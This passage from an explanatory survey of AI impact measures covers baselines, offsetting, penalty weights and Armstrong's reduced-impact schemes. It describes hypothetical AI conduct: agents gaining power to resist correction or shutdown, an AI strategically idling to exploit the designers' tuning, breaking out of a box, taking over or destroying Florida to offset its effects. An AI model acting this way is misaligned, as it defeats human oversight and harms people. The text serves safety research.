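where b is the state the assistant would be in if it had done nothing. This has the form u − μR. The task goal u is the assistant's best guess at the true reward, and R is the average ability it has lost compared with doing nothing. The weight μ is p/(1 − p), so it depends on how soon the person is likely to speak. If that takes 100 steps on average, μ is about 0.01, and if it takes two steps, μ is 1.

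Unlike AUP, this formula rewards gains in ability, so the assistant benefits from acquiring power. Turner and colleagues warn that in some settings an agent might use such power to stop people from correcting it. The game leaves out this danger because the assistant can't affect when the person speaks. The formula therefore supports keeping options open, but it doesn't justify trusting an agent that collects as many options as it can.

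Turner and colleagues tested how well an AUP agent plays the game, though they didn't derive AUP from it. In one grid world the agent could shove a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in another it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The agent learned its true goal after ten steps. Over 1,000 random goals, it did better than an ordinary agent 78 per cent of the time in the crate world but only 49 per cent of the time in the world with the person. It beat the ordinary agent by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the true goal was to reach a target without the side effect, and lost by only 2 and 20 points when the true goal was the exact opposite.

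At the pool, such a robot would have a reason to go around the bucket until the widow explained what was in it. As with AUP's auxiliary goals, this works only if some of the possible goals depend on the particular molecules in that water. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the goals' probabilities are hard to specify in practice.

They also warn that describing a motive mathematically doesn't show how to train an AI to have it. A designer can write down "finish the task but keep other options open", but an AI rewarded for acting that way may learn a different motive. They think progress towards a low-impact superintelligence has to begin with a better understanding of how AIs generalise from their training.

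In the game, the person explains everything at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that an agent should do better if it keeps updating its reward function as it interacts with its designer and its surroundings, because the designer then has less to get right at the start. For example, the widow wouldn't need to think of the bucket until the robot came near it.

### How much the robot has to learn

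Specifying what the robot may change can take far less information than describing everything people value. With ten carpets, each either clean or dirty, the owner has to give at most ten yes-or-no answers about which ones the robot may dirty. A complete description of her preferences would have to rank all 1,024 combinations of clean and dirty carpets and cover everything else in her life. The robot also only needs answers about things its task might affect.

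The other sources don't all save as much work. Shah and colleagues' method infers whatever Alice seems to want, including tasks such as harvesting apples, and they are unsure whether a robot should act on those. They suggest separating conditions to maintain, such as unbroken vases, from the task Alice was doing. Turner and colleagues' assistant needs little information at first, but the person must eventually reveal the entire true reward function, so their game postpones the work of specifying human values without reducing it.

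Asking takes more work when the answer depends on circumstances. The widow might let the robot spill the water to reach a drowning child but not to answer the phone. Zhang and colleagues considered such conditional permissions, for example allowing an inner door to stay open only while the outer doors are shut. In the worst case, the robot would have to plan for as many cases as there are states of the world.

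## What counts as the AI doing nothing?

Every impact penalty compares the world with a baseline, meant to be the world in which the AI did nothing extra. In a room where only the robot moves, the baseline is easy to picture, because without the robot the room would stay as it was. Elsewhere, other people, machines and the weather keep changing things. If the owner of the plain water empties her bucket into the pool, a robot that compares the pool with how it looked an hour ago will count the change as a side effect.

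### Three baselines

Let sₜ be the state of the world after t steps. Krakovna and colleagues compare three candidates for the baseline state b. The number in brackets is how many steps the agent acts for before it switches to the no-op.

| Baseline | Symbol | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | the world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step |
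| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its latest action |

Work on safe exploration mostly used the starting state as its baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein's ¬X, in which nobody ever turns the AI on, is a version of the inaction baseline. AUP uses stepwise inaction, comparing each action with taking no action in the same state.

### The sushi and the vase

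To test the starting state as a baseline, Krakovna and colleagues designed a small simulated restaurant with a conveyor belt. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent only has to cross the room, which takes the same time whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt.

Under the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP penalise the agent when the person eats the sushi, just as if the agent had destroyed it. The agent therefore has a reason to take the food away, as with the meal in the basic future-task method. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Both inaction baselines avoid it, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

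Krakovna and colleagues' later paper on future tasks gives a formal test for interference, which requires that an agent with no task do nothing. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty or bonus for side effects remains. If any policy then scores better than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

Freezing the world can do harm even when its current state is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a grid in which the state of the world is a position, and a person gradually moves it towards the best square. The position is already good by the time an AI becomes available. Staying there forever would be worth about 4.1 on average, while letting the person carry on without the AI is worth about 7.8. An AI that froze the grid would therefore destroy almost half of that value, but its penalty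 would be zero if the baseline were the starting state.

The inaction baseline also fails in another of Krakovna and colleagues' small worlds, where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so saving it makes the world differ from the baseline. The agent can then remove that difference by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

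An example with invented numbers shows why the agent would put the vase back on the belt. Suppose the penalty R is relative reachability, with γ at 0.9 and only two target states, an intact vase and a broken one. After the rescue, breaking the vase takes three steps, one for the agent to put it back and two for the belt to carry it over the edge. The broken state therefore has a reachability of 0.73, compared with 1 in the baseline, and R is about 0.14 at every step the vase stays off the belt. If the agent puts the vase back, R falls to about 0.1, then 0.05, then zero. Over ten steps, the total penalty is about 1.4 for keeping the vase safe and 0.15 for breaking it. The agent has already collected its reward for the rescue, so it breaks the vase to reduce the penalty.

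If the discount factor γ is 1, the penalty ignores delay, so the agent would have no reason to break the vase now when it could still do so later. But a measure that counts gains as well as losses would still penalise the agent for leaving the vase intact, because the vase is broken in the baseline world.

Stepwise inaction removes the incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, and the next comparison starts from that state. The agent receives the penalty for each change only once, at the same time as the reward.

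### When stopping causes the damage

In 2018 this made stepwise inaction look like the best of the three, though Krakovna and colleagues already knew of a problem. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent can spill it without a penalty. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that requires continuous action and becomes dangerous if the agent suddenly stops. A measure that counts gains would even penalise the agent for steering, because steering preserves the options that a crash would destroy.

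Stepwise inaction can also miss damage that comes later. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. Right after this action, the vase is intact, as it is in the baseline. When the vase breaks later, it also breaks in the baseline, because by then the baseline starts with the vase on the belt. There is therefore no difference between the two at any step.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onwards. The agent makes one forecast from its actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares the two. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V_i(s) with an average over the whole forecast:

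RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V_i(s after k no-ops)

The sum starts at k = 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the only goal is to have an intact vase, and the belt will break the vase three steps after the agent puts it there. In the forecast from the actual state, the vase is intact only at k = 0, 1 and 2. These steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, so the weighted average is about 0.27. In the forecast from the baseline, the vase stays intact throughout, so the average is 1. The penalty is the difference, 0.73, whereas the comparison without rollouts gave no penalty.

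Turner and colleagues had compared the two forecasts at only one later step. This is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. In this example, a comparison two steps ahead would reveal no problem. Whoever sets the length of the forecast therefore decides how far into the future the agent is responsible for its effects.

### Closing the door

Rollouts don't help when the task requires an action with a delayed side effect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase.

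Suppose the broken vase adds 1 to R. When the agent opens the door, the forecast includes the broken vase because it is based on the agent doing nothing from then on. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of μ, even if it means to close the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it takes an extra step and doesn't cancel the first penalty. If the measure counts gains, closing the door adds a second penalty of μ, since the vase then survives only because the agent acted.

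*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version of the problem. An agent accelerates along a straight road, and the car then keeps moving by default. Further on, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent incurred the penalty for the predicted death when it accelerated, so it has no reason to brake at the light.

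The inaction baseline compares the house with one whose door stayed shut, and the road with one on which the car never set off, so the agent has a reason to close the door and to brake. Both actions are offsetting, because each cancels an effect of something the agent did earlier. The table below summarizes the cases, using relative reachability with γ below 1.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
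|---|---|---|---|
| A person is about to eat the sushi | takes the sushi away | lets the person eat | lets the person eat |
| The agent has rescued a vase and collected its reward | leaves the vase safe | puts it back to break | leaves the vase safe |
| Coffee in a car on a bend | penalises a spill | penalises a spill | ignores a spill |
| The agent puts a vase on the belt | penalises the breakage | penalises the breakage | penalises it only with rollouts |
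| The agent has opened the door | closes it | closes it | leaves it open |

The starting state fails only in the first row, but that row stands for every place where anybody else is doing anything.

### Which effects belong to the task?

Under a rule against offsetting, the agent would leave the rescued vase intact but also leave the door open, while under a rule in favour of it, the agent would close the door but also undo the rescue. According to Vika, the agent should not undo the rescue because the task was to have an intact vase, whereas opening the door was only a way of getting to the shop. A baseline contains no information about what the task is for, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

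Krakovna therefore returned to the inaction baseline and relied on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. The agent in the vase world earned its reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it instead earned 1 for every step on which the vase was intact, then in the numerical example it would gain 1 − 0.14μ per step by leaving the vase alone, and would do so whenever μ was below about 7. She told AXRP that the one-off reward had been a poor design anyway. In the first version of that world, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again to collect the reward.

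This solution requires more from the people who write the reward. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that people would want a cure for cancer because of its effects, such as patients living longer and doing things with their extra years. None of those effects happen in the world where the AI never acted. If the reward covers only the invention of the cure, the AI has a reason to invent it and then prevent anyone from using it. Krakovna agreed that the good consequences of a task are hard to specify and to separate from side effects. If an AI builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, people want it to clean up the pollution but leave the electricity on. She thought that making this distinction might require information about human preferences.

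Her other suggestion is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the vase would be safe in the comparison world, so the agent would have no reason to put it back on the belt. On the way to the shop, the agent would not yet have earned a reward, so the door would still be shut in the comparison world and the agent would have a reason to close it. The method works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress on the task, and it needs rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects. In the interview, Krakovna described the method as a bit hacky and said she had no good answer to the general problem.

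Naiff and Goel propose using a time window to separate good offsetting from bad. An agent could choose a plan for the next τ steps and compare the outcome with doing nothing over the same period. Within this window it has a reason to undo temporary effects, so it closes the door. It has no reason to undo anything from before the window, which matters because people may have come to rely on old changes. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago and families have since moved to the far bank, demolishing the bridge would do far more harm than building it did. But the window does not protect the vase, because the agent can rescue it and break it within a few steps. The agent also receives no penalty for damage that appears after the window closes.

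The inaction baseline also has a technical drawback. Computing it requires the time elapsed since the agent started, whereas stepwise inaction requires only the previous state. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward doesn't depend on the path the agent took. Vika suggests picking one state at random from the forecast of a world without the agent's actions and using it as a fixed baseline. Alternatively, the agent could receive a single penalty at the start for how its whole plan compares with doing nothing, but it would then need a complete model of its surroundings.

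Chance events complicate the baseline further. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person has a 10 per cent chance of walking into the room and knocking over a vase. If the baseline is an average over all possible futures, it gives the intact vase a value of 0.9. The agent would then receive a penalty of 0.9 if the person broke the vase, the same penalty as if nobody came and the agent broke it. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare each run with a baseline in which the same chance events occur. A simulator can produce this baseline by replaying its random numbers, but the researchers don't know how to produce it in the real world.

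### Choosing the no-op

The two inaction baselines also require someone to specify which action is the no-op. Grid worlds usually have a "stay put" action, but Krakovna told AXRP that outside them, doing nothing is "not so well defined". For the car, it could mean holding the wheel still, following the road, pulling over or never leaving the garage. If it meant following the road, spilling the coffee would count as an impact again, but Krakovna and colleagues think a default like that is hard to define without referring to a particular task. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy that does what normally happens and using it as the no-op.

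Marklund and colleagues avoid the question by leaving the agent out. They describe how each action changes the world, as usual, but add a separate description, P_∅, of how the world changes when nobody has deployed the agent. They call the expected value of that world by human standards the *baseline value*, and count an AI as detrimental if it does worse. They use the baseline to judge how well an AI has done, rather than to restrain it as impact measures do.

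A world where the AI is idle can be very different from one where the AI is absent. Suppose a swimming pool replaces its lifeguard with a robot, and a child drowns while the robot stands still. If the robot's impact is measured against a baseline where it takes the no-op, the drowning doesn't count, because the child would have drowned in that case too. If the baseline is a pool that never bought the robot, the drowning counts in full, because the human lifeguard would still have been there to save the child.

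Marklund and colleagues compare their baseline value with others in the literature. Some theoretical models measure performance against a world in which no optimisation takes place. Researchers who test agents on games often use an agent that acts at random. In the building game Minecraft, this comes close to doing nothing, because random actions would hardly affect a city. In other settings, random actions could be disastrous. On the bend, a car that steered at random would crash just like one that didn't steer. Marklund and colleagues reject random action as a baseline because its meaning changes so much between environments.

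They also cite a 2021 proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision over to a person. Her baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. This suits the car better, because the person would take the wheel and the coffee would stay in the cup. But it requires someone ready and able to take over, and the agent must predict what that person would do. If a surgical robot is halfway through an operation that no human can perform, handing over may be as harmful as stopping.

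Another baseline is whatever people expected the agent to do. Passengers expect a car to follow the road, so the crash on the bend would no longer be the default. But expectations are hard to determine, and a person can be undecided about what was predictable. Bad habits would also become part of the baseline once people expected them, so if an owner had come to expect broken vases, breaking another would be excused.

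A commenter on Vika's post, adamShimi, asked whether the agent could compare both braking and not braking with the world as it is now, since killing the pedestrian would be a much larger change than stopping the car. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give an agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down. The agent has many options now, while it is running, and would lose nearly all of them if it let people switch it off. The penalty would treat that loss as an enormous impact.

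### Is the baseline a value judgement?

The same commenter pointed out that the default outcome is sometimes bad, as with the pedestrian, and asked whether an impact measure should treat good and bad defaults differently. Krakovna answered that the baseline is meant to describe only what happens by default. Its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. If somebody dies while the AI is not deployed, the death is not part of the AI's impact. Deciding what *should* happen would usually require human input about each environment, which impact measures are generally designed to avoid.

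Armstrong thought the pedestrian example showed that an agent needs to understand what the things around it are, because killing a pedestrian is much worse than startling a pigeon. Krakovna replied that the measure should distinguish the two. In her view, the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, including one on a pigeon, and the measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight because it removes more options. She accepted that impact measures probably need some knowledge of what things are.

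Her division of labour keeps one kind of value out of the baseline. Nobody has to know what is in the bucket to agree that the robot shouldn't be penalised when the owner empties it herself. But the lifeguard robot's impact depends on whether it is compared with an idle robot or with the person it replaced, and choosing between those comparisons takes a judgement about responsibility that physics can't settle. Turner made the related point in the same discussion that people are already steering the world towards their goals. The starting-state baseline relies on what they have arranged so far, while the inaction baseline also relies on what they will do next.

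Neither assumption covers accidents well. Suppose a gust of wind is about to tip the widow's bucket into the pool, and the robot could easily catch it. The bucket falls in the world where the robot does nothing, so relative reachability gives the robot no reason to catch it, and AUP would penalise the robot for doing so. With the starting state as its baseline, the robot would save the bath water, but it would also stop the widow if she decided to pour the water away.

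## Can a low-impact AI still be useful?

A robot that lets the widow's bucket fall because catching it would count as impact is safe but not very useful. How much a low-impact AI will do depends first on μ, the weight of its impact penalty R.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has three plans:

| Plan | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Do the small job | 0.99 | 0.01 |
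| Take over | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

Taking over scores slightly higher on the task because the AI can then guard against every remaining way of failing. The small job beats doing nothing if 0.99 − 0.01μ is above zero, so μ must be below 99. It beats the takeover if 0.99 − 0.01μ is greater than 0.9999 − 0.9μ, so μ must be above about 0.011. The AI is both safe and useful for any μ between these two values.

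Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious way to find this range, which is to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then reduce it until u increases. If the designers start at 1,000 and keep halving μ, the AI does nothing until μ reaches 62.5, when it does the small job.

But nobody knows beforehand how wide the safe range is. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might take a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range entirely on the next one. If the small job had a penalty of 0.89 instead of 0.01, the safe range would shrink to between 0.99 and 1.11. Halving from 1,000 would then go from 1.95, where the AI does nothing, to 0.98, where it takes over. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that other common tuning methods can fail in the same way.

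There may be no safe range of μ, which Armstrong and Levinstein consider the central failure. Once it is clear that the AI has done something, people will report and discuss it, and the news might affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future of AI. If this raises the small job's R to 0.9, the job has the same penalty as the takeover, and the takeover scores 0.0099 higher at every μ. The AI then takes over if μ is below 1.11 and does nothing if μ is above it. A value of μ can make the AI choose the small job only if that job earns more u per unit of R than the takeover, which earns 1.11. The news reduces the small job's figure from 99 to 1.10.

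Replacing the weight with a limit doesn't solve this. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers can treat μ as standing for a constraint, such as "maximise u, but keep R below 0.05". That may be easier to specify, and it selects the small job in the original table. But after the news, any limit that allows the small job also allows the takeover. Naiff and Goel suggest borrowing a rule from finance, where an investor rejects a portfolio if another offers a higher return for the same risk. After the news, that rule would discard the small job, because the takeover achieves more at the same R.

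As with the three buckets, no choice of μ can fix a penalty that ranks plans wrongly. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions produce the same output, but one releases two tonnes of oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. The AI chooses the poisonous one at every μ for which it runs the plant at all.

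Even if a safe range exists, the designers may not notice that they have left it. Naiff and Goel observe that the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that the designers don't. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 post *Reduced impact AI* also worried that the AI could exploit the designers' search for a suitable μ. In the original table, the small job is worth 0.37 to the AI when μ is 62.5. If the AI does nothing, the designers will halve μ again, and the same job will be worth 0.68. An AI that cared about the scores of its later versions could therefore do nothing until μ was too low to restrain it. Armstrong replied that his proposed barriers to acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate) could prevent this.

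### Exempting one message

Armstrong and Levinstein can't list every harm they want to avoid, but they usually know what benefit they want. They therefore suggest exempting that benefit from the penalty.

*Reduced impact AI* gives the example of a comet heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon but lack the data to aim it. Armstrong wants a superintelligent AI, free to move around, to supply the coordinates and then switch itself off without doing anything else. An ordinary impact penalty would rule this out, since the AI's answer determines whether the planet remains habitable.

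His solution is to assume the AI's message, O, on both sides of the comparison. With the coarse-grained measure, where X is the event that the AI is turned on and V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

Nothing that follows from the message counts towards the penalty any more, including the news that the AI has saved the planet. In the table, this could bring the small job's penalty back down to 0.01 while leaving the takeover's at 0.9.

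The formula requires that the message could also appear when the AI is off, so Armstrong connects the output wire to a noisy gas that types at random. The gas would produce a particular 40-bit set of coordinates only about once in a trillion attempts, but as with the noisy wire, even that small a chance is enough. The harder problem is how the AI would explain such a message. If sensible coordinates appear even though X failed, it is far more likely that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, turned the AI on than that the gas produced them by chance. At Daniel Dewey's suggestion, Armstrong therefore specifies that the gas produced the message.

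One reader doubted this would be enough. The chance of the gas typing a particular one-kilobyte message is 1 in 2⁸¹⁹², so the AI might find it more plausible that aliens were manipulating the gas or that the AI itself was in a simulation. An AI that believed only its immediate surroundings were simulated might see no harm in destroying everything beyond them. The reader recommended very short messages, perhaps a single bit at a time.

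The exemption does not make the message itself safe. Armstrong calls the output channel "intrinsically unsafe" and claims only that it would be the one unsafe part of the system. Another reader pointed out that the AI could choose coordinates that would only shrink the comet and divert it towards a city. A persuasive letter or a set of blueprints could do far more damage, and R would still be zero. Armstrong would limit the output to coordinates, and he considered applying a reduced penalty to the message's effects instead of none.

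A third reader asked why this was better than locking the AI in a box with a single output wire. Armstrong admitted that for the moment there was little difference. One advantage that emerged from the discussion is that the penalty gives the AI a reason to close every route except the message, and a smarter AI does this better. A physical box becomes less reliable as the AI gets smarter, because it has to withstand the AI's attempts to get out.

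### Conditioning on success

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to restrict what the message can do. They put a substitute in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector, that would send a sensible message if the AI were off, so a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI is on. By itself, this would only motivate the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly. The designers therefore assume a later announcement of success, A, instead of the message on both sides of the comparison.

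In one example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off (¬X), a random selector picks one instead. A is the announcement that the chosen stock did better than all the others. The random selector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that stock, so P(A | ¬X) is 1/1,000. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's pick won with the world in which a random pick won.

The two worlds look much alike if the AI only predicts the best stock, but if it sabotages the other 999 companies to make its stock win, they look very different and R is large. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of a good outcome that people might have reached anyway. If the AI picks the winner one time in five, it has raised people's chance of success 200-fold.

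A only has to identify success in the world where the AI is off, and nobody in that world is trying to fake it. "Make sure A happens" would be a bad goal to give the AI, because the AI could force people to make the announcement.

Armstrong and Levinstein add that success without the AI must not be too unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a criminal rigging the market in favour of the random pick is 1 in 10 million, while the chance of the pick succeeding by honest luck is 1 in 1,000. Luck is then 10,000 times likelier, so nearly all the worlds in the comparison contain no criminal. If A had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening by luck, nearly all of those worlds would contain a criminal, and a world where the AI rigged the market would look much like them.

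The method also helps with Filan's cancer-cure problem, in which an AI might invent a cure and then stop people from using it. Suppose the AI picks one of a million candidate drugs, and A is the announcement that the drug works. In the comparison world, a random pick turned out to be a cure and patients took it. Suppressing the cure would make the real world differ from that one, so the AI has no reason to do it. But the method can only find answers that a substitute could have found by chance.

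### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong felt that exempting an output channel was cheating. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), he proposed a way to get a large effect from AIs whose penalty has no exemption.

An asteroid is going to hit the Earth, and a laser could destroy it if somebody supplied the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob. Alice supplies x and Bob supplies y. If Y is the event that Bob is on, Alice maximises

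E[u − μR | ¬Y]

so Alice's goal depends only on worlds in which Bob is off. Bob's goal likewise depends only on worlds in which Alice is off.

Suppose u is 1 for a correct coordinate and 0 otherwise, and μ is 2. When Bob is off, the laser receives a random y-coordinate, which is right one time in a million. A correct x then changes the Earth's chance of survival by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001 and Alice gains almost 1 by supplying it. If worlds with Bob on counted too, R would be close to 1, and a correct x would be worth about −1. Bob's calculation is the same. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser receives two correct coordinates and destroys the asteroid. The penalty still deters both AIs from escaping the box or hiding something dangerous in the coordinates, because either action would have a large impact even with the other AI off.

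The design doesn't rely on tricking Alice, although one commenter thought that an AI would realise it was being tricked. Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on, but worlds with Bob on don't count towards Alice's goal, however probable they are. Armstrong said he wanted to avoid defining hard concepts, such as deflecting the asteroid "without having undue impact on the world". Low impact in general seemed easier to define, and a false assumption seemed much easier still.

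Another commenter made the fair point that Alice's numbers must allow for people getting the y-coordinate some other way. If an observatory had a 10 per cent chance of working out y, Alice's R would be 0.1 instead of one in a million, and a correct x would be worth only 0.8.

A third, more damaging objection is that Alice's calculations assume the asteroid will almost certainly hit, so the penalty doesn't count any harm that would appear only after the expected impact. The commenter imagined an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and recruits only savers who won't want their money back before the asteroid arrives. The asteroid is then destroyed, so the savers survive and lose their money.

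Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the coordinate was safe. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she argued, they can build a safe AI that only solves the equations. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" coordinate might affect the world in a way nobody intended.

Most problems are harder than a pair of coordinates to divide into two halves that are useless on their own. A reader suggested to Armstrong a way to divide any yes-or-no question. The designers choose a second, unimportant question that people can't answer and whose two possible answers are equally likely. Bob answers this second question, and Alice reports only whether the two questions have the same answer. Together, their outputs reveal the answer to the first question. But each AI assumes that the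 other's output is a coin flip, which would make the combined result a coin flip too, with no effect.

### When the AIs can see each other

The scheme works only while Alice and Bob have no evidence about each other. Armstrong and Levinstein consider what happens if Alice and Bob are mobile robots. Alice would have to act as though Bob were off while watching Bob work. The only worlds that fit what Alice sees and in which Bob is off are bizarre, such as one where somebody has built a convincing fake Bob. Alice would plan for the least improbable of these worlds, and nobody can predict what that plan would be.

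To let the AIs act in the world, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice could learn general rules for having a low impact when Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world" and "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". Alice could then write these rules into a second robot, which would physically aim the laser. They hope the rules would still hold when that robot found Bob running.

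One difficulty is that the robot might learn the rule too broadly and refuse to aim the laser even when aiming it would work. Armstrong and Levinstein think they could handle this by conditioning on success, since everyone can tell whether the asteroid has missed. They have no similar answer to a second difficulty, which is that the robot might follow a rule under which nothing happens if Bob is off, but a nuclear war starts if Bob is on. Alice's goal depends only on worlds where Bob is off, and a robot with this rule is harmless in those worlds, so Alice has no reason to prefer a robot that is harmless in both cases.

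The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the same problem with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and people first examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements imply different colours for emeralds that people first examine after that date.

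The arbitrary switch in the definition of "grue" isn't a good reason to exclude it, because which colours need a switch depends on which words a language treats as basic. In a language with basic words for grue and for "bleen", which swaps green and blue, green is the colour with the switch, since it means grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Likewise, "nothing, or else a nuclear war" looks artificial to people, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to define what makes a category natural.

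Armstrong later proposed requiring that a superintelligent observer, looking at what Alice produced, could not tell that Bob's being on or off was important to it. A robot whose program never refers to Bob, even indirectly, should behave the same way in both cases. Indirect references are the difficulty, because the program could refer, for example, to whether the asteroid has been destroyed, which happens only if Bob was on. Armstrong thought the idea was promising but said it still had holes.

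### Is anything worth wanting low-impact?

All of these schemes respond to the objection that anything important enough to want from a powerful AI is high-impact by definition. In *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015), Armstrong writes that his reduced-impact ideas all combine a restriction with some "trick" that allows a larger effect.

When people ask for low impact, they normally mean the least impact that the task allows. If they ask an AI to paint every car pink, they accept that the cars will be pink and that their owners will notice. But as with the cancer cure, if the penalty covers all of the task's consequences, the AI has a reason to stop people from seeing the colour. If the penalty exempts all of them, the AI could use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are finished.

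One possible rule is to allow only consequences that most ways of doing the task share. This would permit noticeable pink paint but rule out paint that replicates, since nearly every pink paint is noticeable and very few replicate. But common consequences aren't always acceptable. When an AI shuts down a nuclear power station, people want it to prevent any leak, even if most ways of shutting the station down would release some radioactivity. Deciding which consequences to allow therefore also seems to depend on values.

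A more modest use for an impact measure is to list a plan's largest effects and ask people to approve them. For many tasks, the list of welcome effects might be short. The measure would help less if it flagged too many effects. Suppose ten people can each make four careful checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 checks in total. If the catastrophic effect is the thousandth on the list, they will not reach it that day.

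In 2019 Turner started a discussion called *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, asking other researchers for their doubts about the approach. One answer quoted Rohin Shah, who thought it hard for a measure that doesn't depend on human values to prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He wrote that impact measures are designed to be safe and independent of human values, usually with little attention to usefulness.

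Krakovna explained that the conflict arises when a measure can't separate what people consider high-impact from what they consider low-impact, because penalising one then penalises the other. One of her examples was the butterfly effects of every action. A measure that ignored these effects might encourage an AI to cause them deliberately. The easiest remedy she could see was to limit how well the AI can model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

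Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, concluded that because AUP focuses on catastrophic side effects, an AI that relied on AUP alone for safety could still do lesser harm. People therefore couldn't safely use it to invent a better widget or advance someone's career. They would have to reserve it for reducing risks to humanity's survival, where lesser harm might be worth accepting.

Turner listed competition among his doubts. If low-impact AIs achieve less, their owners have a reason to lower the penalty, and the first owner to lower it too far or drop it could cause the disaster the others were avoiding.

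*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, the version of the question on Turner's website, quotes an objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wants AI systems that help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AIs. He worries that the world will change faster and faster until people no longer understand it well enough to steer it. He asks what "low impact" would mean for an AI whose job is to help them steer, and in what sense the bad outcomes would involve more impact than the intended ones. He thinks the concept fits a situation in which people could build an AI that would transform the world, have all decided not to, and are mainly afraid of doing so by accident. He considers that situation quite unlikely.

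Armstrong's schemes answer part of this objection. They suit tasks whose result people can specify in advance, such as a pair of coordinates, a stock or a drug. Conditioning on success might even work for a single treaty, with a human diplomat as the substitute in the box and an announcement ten years later that the treaty had held. It is much harder to see how the schemes would apply to an AI that advises a government every day, because no single announcement would capture the combined effect of its advice.

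## Can an AI keep its penalty low and still do great harm?

Schemes for getting useful work out of a low-impact AI exempt some effects and rely on the penalty R to rule out the rest. Yudkowsky doubted in 2012 that it would. In the comments on Armstrong's post of that year, he predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought an AI given a huge penalty to minimise over the whole world would be likely to exert a lot of power.

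### Destroying Florida to stay on course

In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks a boxed AI whether a computer program will ever stop running, and the AI answers yes. Reading the answer makes the person sneeze, which happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. This is offsetting again, but on a scale that requires the AI to overpower anyone who objects.

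Paul Christiano shared some of Yudkowsky's pessimism but thought this objection failed. He pointed out that the AI can always do nothing, so with u between 0 and 1 and μ at 1, it would be enough if deploying nanotechnology reliably carried a penalty of at least 1. He also argued that the sneeze would add almost nothing to the penalty. A hurricane depends on a huge number of chance events, and an AI that can't track nearly all of them will give the hurricane the same probability whether or not somebody sneezes.

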